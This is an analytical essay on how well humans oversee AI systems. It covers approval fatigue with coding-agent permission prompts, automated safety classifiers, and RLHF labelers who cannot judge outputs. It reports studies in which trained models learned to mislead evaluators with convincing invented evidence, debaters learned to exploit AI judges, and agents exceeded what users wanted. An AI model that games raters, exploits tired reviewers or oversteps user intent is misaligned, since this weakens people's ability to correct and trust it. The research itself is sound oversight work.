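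Prinzel (2002) notes in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* that people monitored a system with constant reliability as poorly in sessions where it caught only 56% of malfunctions as in those where it caught 87.5%. Trusting the less accurate system this much wasn't reasonable, because it missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Consistency seems to have mattered more than accuracy, perhaps because nothing prompted people to revise their first impression.

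Complacency also depended on having other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later studies, likewise finds complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who answers prompts in the middle of other work has such competing tasks, but someone whose whole job is to check outputs may not.

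Prinzel's own experiment measured self-efficacy before the monitoring began. Thirty people, most of them pilots or student pilots, first did a half-hour vigilance task and rated their confidence in their ability to do it. Prinzel split them at the median rating into high and low self-efficacy groups, which had performed equally well on the task. A week later, they began four half-hour sessions in a flight simulation like the one from 1993. Their monitoring score averaged the share of failures they caught and the share of false alarms they avoided, so 0.5 was no better than guessing and 1 was perfect.

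The high self-efficacy group scored 0.89 and the low group 0.74. People with low self-efficacy who supervised the constant system did worse than those in any other condition, and Prinzel concluded that only they had become complacent. As the theory of giving up predicts, equally skilled people monitored less well if they had doubted themselves beforehand.

High self-efficacy also had a drawback. Participants could hand the steering task to the automation when the workload became heavy. In the low self-efficacy group 87% did so, but nobody in the high group did, and the high group reported a higher workload. Prinzel adds that the low group then monitored better than the high group under heavy workload, though the reported detection scores don't separate heavy from light workload.

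This experiment's results warrant some caution. Prinzel did not assign self-efficacy at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as anxiety. The difference between the groups is also suspiciously large. The reported statistics imply that self-efficacy group accounted for about 90% of the variation between participants, far more than a short questionnaire normally explains. A replication with reviewers of AI outputs would be more useful than further argument about the original.

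### Looking for something rare

Errors are also easier to miss when there are few of them. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Even rarer targets may be missed more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

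Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. Rarity raised the criterion, the amount of evidence people needed before they reported a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from other items. Professional searchers, such as radiologists, showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true effect on the criterion is probably smaller, because the smaller studies found larger effects, a sign that journals may have favored striking results.

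Part of this shift can be sensible. Suppose that, as in the model of checking, p is the share of bad outputs, L the loss from missing one and k the cost of rejecting a good one. Signal detection theory gives the criterion with the lowest expected cost:

t = ln[(1 − p) × k / (p × L)] / d′

If d′ is 2, one output in a hundred is bad, and missing a bad output is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the best rejection threshold t is 2.3. A reviewer using it rejects only 10% of the bad outputs. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the best t is 0 and the reviewer rejects 84% of the bad outputs. Reviewers who experience the delay from every wrong rejection, but seldom hear about the errors they miss, may act as though the two mistakes were equally harmful.

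Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem for reviewers, because many tell people after each item whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback makes the shift larger, presumably because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. They suggest that people without feedback may take a long run of finding nothing as a sign that they can't recognize the target. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report rare items. If self-doubt is the reason, its effect is the opposite of what Bandura's account predicts.

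### A dangerous command among routine prompts

All three effects could operate in Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among routine prompts. A research vendor had recruited them for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Approving the command did no harm because only the text of the prompt had been changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its auto mode classifier on the same commands.

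Anthropic gives the totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The remaining cells follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added little. Testers were also less likely to block the commands that the classifier missed (5.2%) than those it caught (14.6%). Some commands were probably harder than others for both to recognize. A second reviewer is most useful when they catch what the first one misses, which the testers rarely did.

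The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This large drop fits the idea of approval fatigue. But it accounts for only roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Had they kept up the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143.

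That estimate assumes the early testers had not already stopped reading. Many professional testers have answered permission prompts for years and may have brought the habit of approving them into the study. The decline could also partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who click quickly may get through more prompts. A better design would place several dangerous commands at random points in each person's session.

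Nobody asked the testers how capable they felt, so the study provides no direct evidence about self-efficacy. A tester may have approved the command because they didn't read it, couldn't understand it, understood it but doubted their reading, or saw no danger in a test environment. The last reason could be sound, since the project wasn't theirs. Players of the browser game described earlier, who knew to look for threats and met many of them, missed about one in three. The commands and the people were different, but the contrast suggests that many people can recognize a dangerous command when they expect one. Inability is therefore unlikely to explain most of the testers' misses, though doubt or inattention might.

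The study also placed only one command per person, so we can learn little about any individual from it. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, so we can't calculate d′ or tell whether testers had a strict criterion for rejecting commands or weren't looking. Because the company was testing its own product, the test commands may have resembled those it designed the classifier to block. 13.6% still isn't a good result, but we shouldn't expect the same rate from a developer guarding a live database.

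### Approval rates in real projects

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts comes from real use, where people do have something to lose. As noted earlier, a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if harmful commands were rare. The 3% rejection rate is equally hard to interpret. If one command in a thousand is harmful, then at most one of every 30 rejections stops a harmful command. The rest must have other reasons, such as a preference for a different approach. A developer could therefore reject 3% of prompts and still miss every harmful one.

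A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%, and the increase to 97% might mean that people became less careful or that the agent got better at proposing what they wanted. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to refuse something, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command to list some files.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that many people want fewer decisions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Sixty-two percent had either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used the mode that skips prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

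Choosing a setting that reduces approval prompts differs from losing attention during a long session. The person makes one decision, perhaps while fully alert, that removes many later chances to check. They may trust the agent, resent the interruptions or think their own checks achieve nothing, and only the last reason could reflect low self-efficacy. Someone who looked only at answered prompts would overlook these users because they receive fewer prompts.

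### When more review makes a system less safe

If attention runs out, each unnecessary request uses up some of what a reviewer needs for the important ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a program called a guard, which gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. The model gives the person's chance of catching a dangerous action as

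r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions they have reviewed so far and C is their capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the twenty-fifth action. Their reliability then falls by two percentage points per action, to 60% at the forty-fifth and 20% at the sixty-fifth, where it stays.

Sending a reviewer fewer actions can reduce the number of dangerous ones that get through. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and spread evenly through the queue. If the guard sends all 100 to the reviewer, the reviewer misses 44% of the dangerous ones on average, so 4.4 get through. If the guard sends only the 40 that look riskiest, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer misses just 6% of those 8, or about 0.5. The guard lets the other 2 through without review, so about 2.5 get through in total.

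The result depends on how well the guard sorts the actions. If the 40 actions included only 5 of the 10 dangerous ones, about 5.3 would get through, and reviewing everything would be safer. In this example, selective review is better as long as the guard lets through no more than 4 of the 10 dangerous actions.

Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately difficult, which a language model and fixed rules had scored for risk.

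| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two-thirds of the actions. However, the reviewer is simulated, and Turan assumed the formula for fatigue rather than fitting it to human behavior. He says the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer never recovers, even after a break. About two-thirds of the actions in the set are dangerous by one person's labels, so the simulation also leaves out the effect of rare errors. Including that effect might strengthen the case for selective review, because a good guard raises the share of dangerous actions among those a person sees. In the small example, the share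 rises from 10% to 20%.

The small example's most important assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early and 5% later. Suppose the reviewer in the example catches 17% of dangerous actions for the first 50 reviews and 5% after that. Then 8.9 of the 10 dangerous actions get through if the person reviews all 100 actions, and 8.6 get through if they review only the chosen 40. Selective review still does slightly better, but neither policy is safe. Sending fewer requests preserves a reviewer's attention, but that helps only if they read the requests.

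### Losing the ability to oversee

The models and experiments so far cover a session or a few days. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the damage accumulates over a longer period, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The argument is that someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while supervising a system that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them. They turn to shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep their skills in practice, so they lose the knowledge needed to judge its output. Because they only watch, they also lose track of what is going on.

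Mitchell and colleagues connect this decline in scrutiny with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare, difficult situations in which the system needs help. They add that if developers train agents on careless approvals, the agents may learn to produce outputs that are easy to approve.

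There is good evidence that attention declines during monitoring, but the claim that months of using agents weaken people's ability to oversee them is more speculative. Some of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people who used AI to do a task, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Such a study doesn't measure whether those people later catch fewer errors. To find out, researchers would have to test the same reviewers repeatedly over many months and compare them with similar people who continued to do the work by hand.

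Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize during a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The reply establishes that the new task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Developers may also adapt by reviewing different things, such as the finished code instead of each command.

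Another objection is that better-aligned systems will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that some failures are unavoidable in systems that serve people with conflicting needs. Their answer supports keeping some oversight, but not necessarily having a person approve every action.

If Mitchell and colleagues are right that reviewers lose skill, the loss may or may not lower their self-efficacy. Reviewers who notice that they can no longer follow the code will doubt themselves, with good reason, but those who don't notice may remain confident, especially if most of what they approve turns out well.

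### The case for automated review

Anthropic concludes from the same weakness that software should take over most approvals. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Riskier actions, such as shell commands, go to a two-stage classifier. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, first checks every such action. If the filter flags one, the classifier reasons about it at more length before deciding.

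Anthropic measured how often actions were wrongly blocked on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, and how often they were wrongly allowed on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

By the formulas above, the second stage raises d′ from 2.9 to 3.6, so it distinguishes better. It also raises t from about −0.1 to 0.8, which means Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. An approver tired of interruptions may drift toward a similar compromise without noticing. The classifier's advantage is that its designers choose the criterion, can measure it, and can expect it to stay the same from the first command to the thousandth.

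The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also include actions that an employee had refused, so some people were paying attention. Anthropic bases its case for auto mode on how people behave on average, and describes the mode as "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

Evidence from real use is consistent with the tester study but weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because their projects are riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they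 don't measure the risk of an ordinary one.

Users still know better than the classifier what they meant by a request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. A developer who doubts their ability to spot malicious code may therefore still be the best judge of whether they asked for an action.

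Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that require no judgment, along with limits on what an agent may do unasked, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. They differ from Anthropic mainly in their concern for what happens to the person once checks are automated. In auto mode, when the classifier has blocked an agent repeatedly, Claude Code returns to asking the user, who may not have looked at a command for hours. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants became poor monitors of a consistent system in about 20 minutes, and a user of auto mode could go weeks before being asked for a decision.

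## Labelers who cannot judge the outputs they rate

A developer who approves a bad command usually damages one project, but a labeler's mistake can spread much further because companies use ratings to train models. Labelers who doubt their judgment, or should doubt it, therefore affect what models learn to do.

### From a rating to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, the company first trains a second program, the reward model, to predict labelers' choices. It then rewards the language model for answers that the reward model scores highly, rather than training it directly on the labelers' choices.

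Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried person approves of it, and how much approval the reward model predicts. Training directly raises only the predicted approval.

The reward model usually predicts labelers' choices with the formula

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

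where r is an answer's score. If a share q of labelers prefer A, the gap in scores that fits best is ln[q / (1 − q)].

Suppose the more fluent of two answers to a hard item is wrong, and 30% of labelers pick it for its fluency while the rest judge correctly. Then 70% choose the correct answer, which scores 0.85 higher. If 60% go by fluency, 40% choose correctly, and the wrong answer scores 0.41 higher.

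Training the language model then magnifies the difference. A common version of this training multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^(gap/β). A smaller β lets the model move further from its original behavior. The last column below assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model initially gave each answer half the time.

| Labelers who go by fluency | Labelers who choose correctly | Correct answer's lead in score | Correct answers after training |
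|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | +0.85 | 99.98% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | −0.41 | 1.7% |

Training can thus correct for a misguided minority, but it turns a modest majority for the wrong answer into near-certainty.

Labelers who cannot judge the answers do less harm by guessing than by choosing the more fluent one when it is wrong. If 60% of labelers toss a coin and 40% judge correctly, 70% still choose the correct answer. If that 60% chose a fluent wrong answer instead, only 40% would be correct. Random guesses weaken the signal but don't reverse it, and collecting more labels averages them out. If 60% copy an AI's wrong suggestion, the wrong answer also wins, and the labelers' agreement makes the label look reliable.

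The table's figures also depend on the reward model being able to recognize a correct answer. Suppose it can detect only fluency, and the fluent answer is right on half the hard items. If 30% of labelers choose by fluency, the fluent answer wins every comparison when it is right and 30% of them when it is wrong, or 65% overall. The reward model then adds 0.62 to the score of any fluent answer, although most labelers judged every item correctly. If 60% of labelers choose by fluency, it adds 1.39.

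Adding raters doesn't help if the text lacks the evidence they need to judge it. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers tried to tell from text alone whether an AI had followed its instructions. They barely agreed, and by majority vote they identified none of the 15 responses in which it had. The task was deliberately difficult, so this is an extreme case.

### Models that became more convincing

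In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes models more persuasive without making them more accurate. They used two models, both small for the time. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Evaluators didn't know whether a model had produced an output before or after the training.

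| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but the trained model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The later programs were harder to read, yet often passed every test the students wrote. Measuring effort alone would not have revealed the problem, because the evaluators had not given up: the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

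How much of this comes from ordinary training is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward model never saw the passages. The language model saw passages cut so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The language model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't reward it for doing so, so it could only learn to be persuasive.

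In a retest with the full passages and a newer model that could reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The retest covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. When the passages were cut again but the newer model was kept, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result.

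The criticism seriously weakens the 2024 experiment as evidence about normal training, but it doesn't invalidate the finding that diligent people approved more wrong answers when the arguments were better. The flaw also illustrates the arithmetic above, because a reward model without the passage, like a labeler without the evidence, can reward only how an answer looks.

Later work suggests that the concern applies beyond this experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of responses rated perfect to more than 80%. On a benchmark about selling products, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimizing for feedback from users, rather than from paid annotators, has led production systems to mislead people.

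### Annotators who see a suggestion

In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 annotators labeled excerpts from community conversations. Half the excerpts were from New York, about health and vaccination, and the rest were from Boston, about local problems. Annotators chose from a list of themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the cost of housing. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, either as text or already highlighted on the screen. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

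On the New York excerpts, majorities of labelers working unaided chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, while majorities of labelers who had seen the suggestions chose 81–87%. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19 out of 200, which would change a researcher's account of why people got vaccinated.

The suggestions also distorted the model's measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the human labels on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right labels and avoiding wrong ones. It scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, but the human labels used as the standard were closer to them the second time.

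Annotators with suggestions were no faster, but they reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they hadn't stopped reading altogether. Because such themes are partly a matter of interpretation, the experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse. Some annotators may have learned what a theme meant from the suggestions. Even so, their agreement with GPT-4 isn't independent evidence that it was right.

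### When checking increases confidence in errors

The obvious remedy is to help labelers check the outputs. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right most of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

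The group with guidance got 73% right and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone got 75%. On average, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research. Many counted finding no contradiction as support for an answer. One, who found the legal material hard to follow, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

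That remark is a clear case of self-doubt leading to deference. Deferring to a system that is right 75% of the time may be sensible for someone who just wants an answer, but it defeats the purpose of labeling, because the company learns nothing about the other 25% from a copied answer. Even with guidance, laypeople often couldn't make up for their lack of specialist knowledge in twenty minutes. Many of GPT-4's suggested questions would have taken a long time to research thoroughly, and experts judged only 39% of them likely to lead a layperson to the right answer.

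Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 study in which people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot. Many may have answered what they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This improves average accuracy as long as the AI makes mistakes in areas that people know, but it leaves the AI's answers unchecked in areas they don't.

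### Critiques, smaller questions and debate

AI critiques, in which a second model points out possible flaws, give a labeler something specific to examine. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, a critique model from 2024, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. A critique can also make reviewers' ratings more similar. In a tiny trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

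Jain and colleagues had people check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people got 71.3% right and the AI got 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made people rely on it too much. The combined system reached 91.3% with evidence alone, so this kind of help improved real detection. But the benefit disappeared as people got better with practice, and the more leading kinds of help began to hurt.

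Decomposition breaks a hard judgment into smaller ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and answer them. People answered the subtasks where the model's confidence was low, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. On questions where the model had low confidence, this method raised accuracy by 25 points for long texts, 18 for expert knowledge and 10 for facts that required a search. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the subtasks covered a conversation's topic but not whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

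A judgment may therefore depend on how the parts fit together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that decomposition helps only if people can judge each part more easily than the whole. A person who answers subtasks also has to trust whoever divided the question and combined the answers, and in this experiment the same AI did both.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. On the low-confidence questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the AI was right and a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong, so most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions.

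In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that a lie is easier to refute than to defend. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent could point out that evidence.

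In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people, using little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. All participants chose between two claims, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again.

| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
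|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. The percentages imply 92 individual judges, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. These judges also started well below the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. Another group read debates before discussing them and reached 63.0%, and the discussion added nothing.

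Debate therefore seems to correct some false beliefs, but the experiment doesn't show that it works better than asking a good model for its answer. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, an older model alone got 75% right, people who could chat with it got 69%, and people who also saw it argue for both answers got 73%.

### Relying on a second AI

Any helper can introduce its own errors. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a language model rewrite research papers without improving the science, and AI reviewers raised the papers' scores by 0.45 points on average. The AI reviewers' scores correlated with one another at 0.49 but with human reviewers' scores at only 0.15. A labeler who relies on such a reviewer may just replace their own taste for good writing with the AI's. A second AI reviewer would add less independent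 evidence than it seems to.

AI judges don't reliably benefit from debate either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training with debate made models less likely to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses. But the researchers expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Limiting the length of arguments worked, but it left debaters less room to explain subtle errors.

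### Pay, time and "cannot judge"

Labelers who doubt their judgment could say so, if the job allows it. Wen and colleagues deliberately set payments that discouraged this. When labelers judged programs, a verdict given with certainty earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. A verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" always earned $2. Someone who was only guessing would average $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting they were unsure. The researchers warn against reading the confidence ratings as real probabilities. They also counted "unsure" as disagreement with the model.

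Jain and colleagues let participants answer "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to avoid it and scored it as an error. Participants made about 25 ratings an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. These conditions come from experiments, and commercial labelers may work under different ones. But any employer that pays by the item or sets a speed target gives labelers a reason to guess, because checking slows them down and the consequences of a wrong label fall on someone else.

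In the earlier example, 60 of 100 labelers go by fluency and choose the wrong answer, and 40 choose correctly. If half of the 60 say they can't judge, the correct answer wins by 40 to 30. But if half of the 40 capable labelers abstain instead because they doubt themselves, the correct answer loses by 60 to 20 rather than 60 to 40. A "cannot judge" button helps only if most of the people who use it really can't judge.

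Carro and colleagues' results suggest that people have some idea of their limits. Judges who had read debates were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. Keeping only those confident judgments meant discarding 72% of all judgments. The remaining labels would also come mostly from easier items, so a company would still need another way to judge the hard ones.

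Labelers can sometimes give partial information instead of abstaining. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. A heart specialist, for example, might rule out heart disease but not know the correct diagnosis. Suppose each question has four options, and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. If a model chooses the ruled-out option 10% of the time, it is probably wrong about 30% of the time, because experts rule out each wrong answer only a third of the time.

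It remains unclear whether labelers' self-efficacy predicts who guesses, copies or abstains. Schroeder and colleagues came closest to measuring self-efficacy. They asked annotators how confident they were in their answers and how well they understood the task, but only afterwards, when the suggestions had already raised confidence. Carro and colleagues asked judges before the debate, but only about their confidence in one answer. Less confident judges improved by about four points more than confident ones. This difference could be due to chance, and it gives no sign that the less confident judges had stopped trying.

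### Approvals that train the next model

People hired to label outputs are no longer the only ones who do it. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that overseeing agents wears down the overseer, point out that developers may treat users' everyday approvals as signs of success. A tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. If training rewards that approval, the agent learns to write more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. Users then have less reason to look closely, so their next approvals contain even less information.

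Mitchell and colleagues offer this loop as an argument and haven't tested it. Each step is plausible, but a company could break the loop by leaving casual approvals out of its training data, or by giving more weight to evidence such as whether the code later failed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of oversight quality, and seeded errors are one option. Without such a check, a company that saw approval rise with every new version of its agent couldn't tell whether the agent had improved or its users had stopped finding the mistakes.

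## How interface design changes scrutiny

An interface can change how much effort a check takes and how much benefit the reviewer expects from it. It can make checking quicker, make unthinking approval slower, or change what reviewers believe about the AI and their own ability. Some designs have changed a different belief from the one their designers intended.

### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes a person think before accepting an AI output. Medicine and aviation used similar steps before AI interfaces did, such as requiring a physician to consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested the idea on AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI recognized the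 right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The results for picking out the ingredient were as follows:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
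| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those meals. It made no difference to overall accuracy. Based on the averages, when the AI was right, people with a forcing step were correct about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. At those rates, forcing would lower total accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, and a reviewer who guards against rare but serious errors might still prefer forcing.

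The three forcing steps did not differ significantly. Waiting 30 seconds worked about as well as answering first, so it is unclear how much independent thought the effect requires. Participants found the forcing interfaces more complex, though not more demanding. Those who liked and trusted the system more also did worse when it was wrong, so user ratings might be a poor way for a company to choose an interface.

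In terms of protection motivation theory, forcing mainly affects response cost. Reviewers who have already worked out an answer have done most of the checking and can quickly compare it with the AI's. Forcing doesn't teach them anything, so it shouldn't make them better at the task. They will probably skip a forcing step, or answer it carelessly, if they can. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across many kinds of task.

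### Physicians who answered first

A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested answering first under harder conditions. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it got nine of the first ten sounds right, then six, five and none in the next three blocks of ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

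Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the sound. The others classified the sound, rated their confidence, saw the verdict and could then revise their answer. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the last block, participants who saw the verdict first scored 64.6%, and those who answered first scored 52.1%. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, the two groups agreed with it on 35% and 48% of the sounds, respectively.

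The trial therefore provides no evidence that answering first helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, but the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 27 points.

Among participants who answered first, unassisted accuracy did not decline over the four blocks, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the fall in their final scores. From the second block on, they would have scored higher by keeping their own answers. Yet their confidence in those answers fell, and it began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

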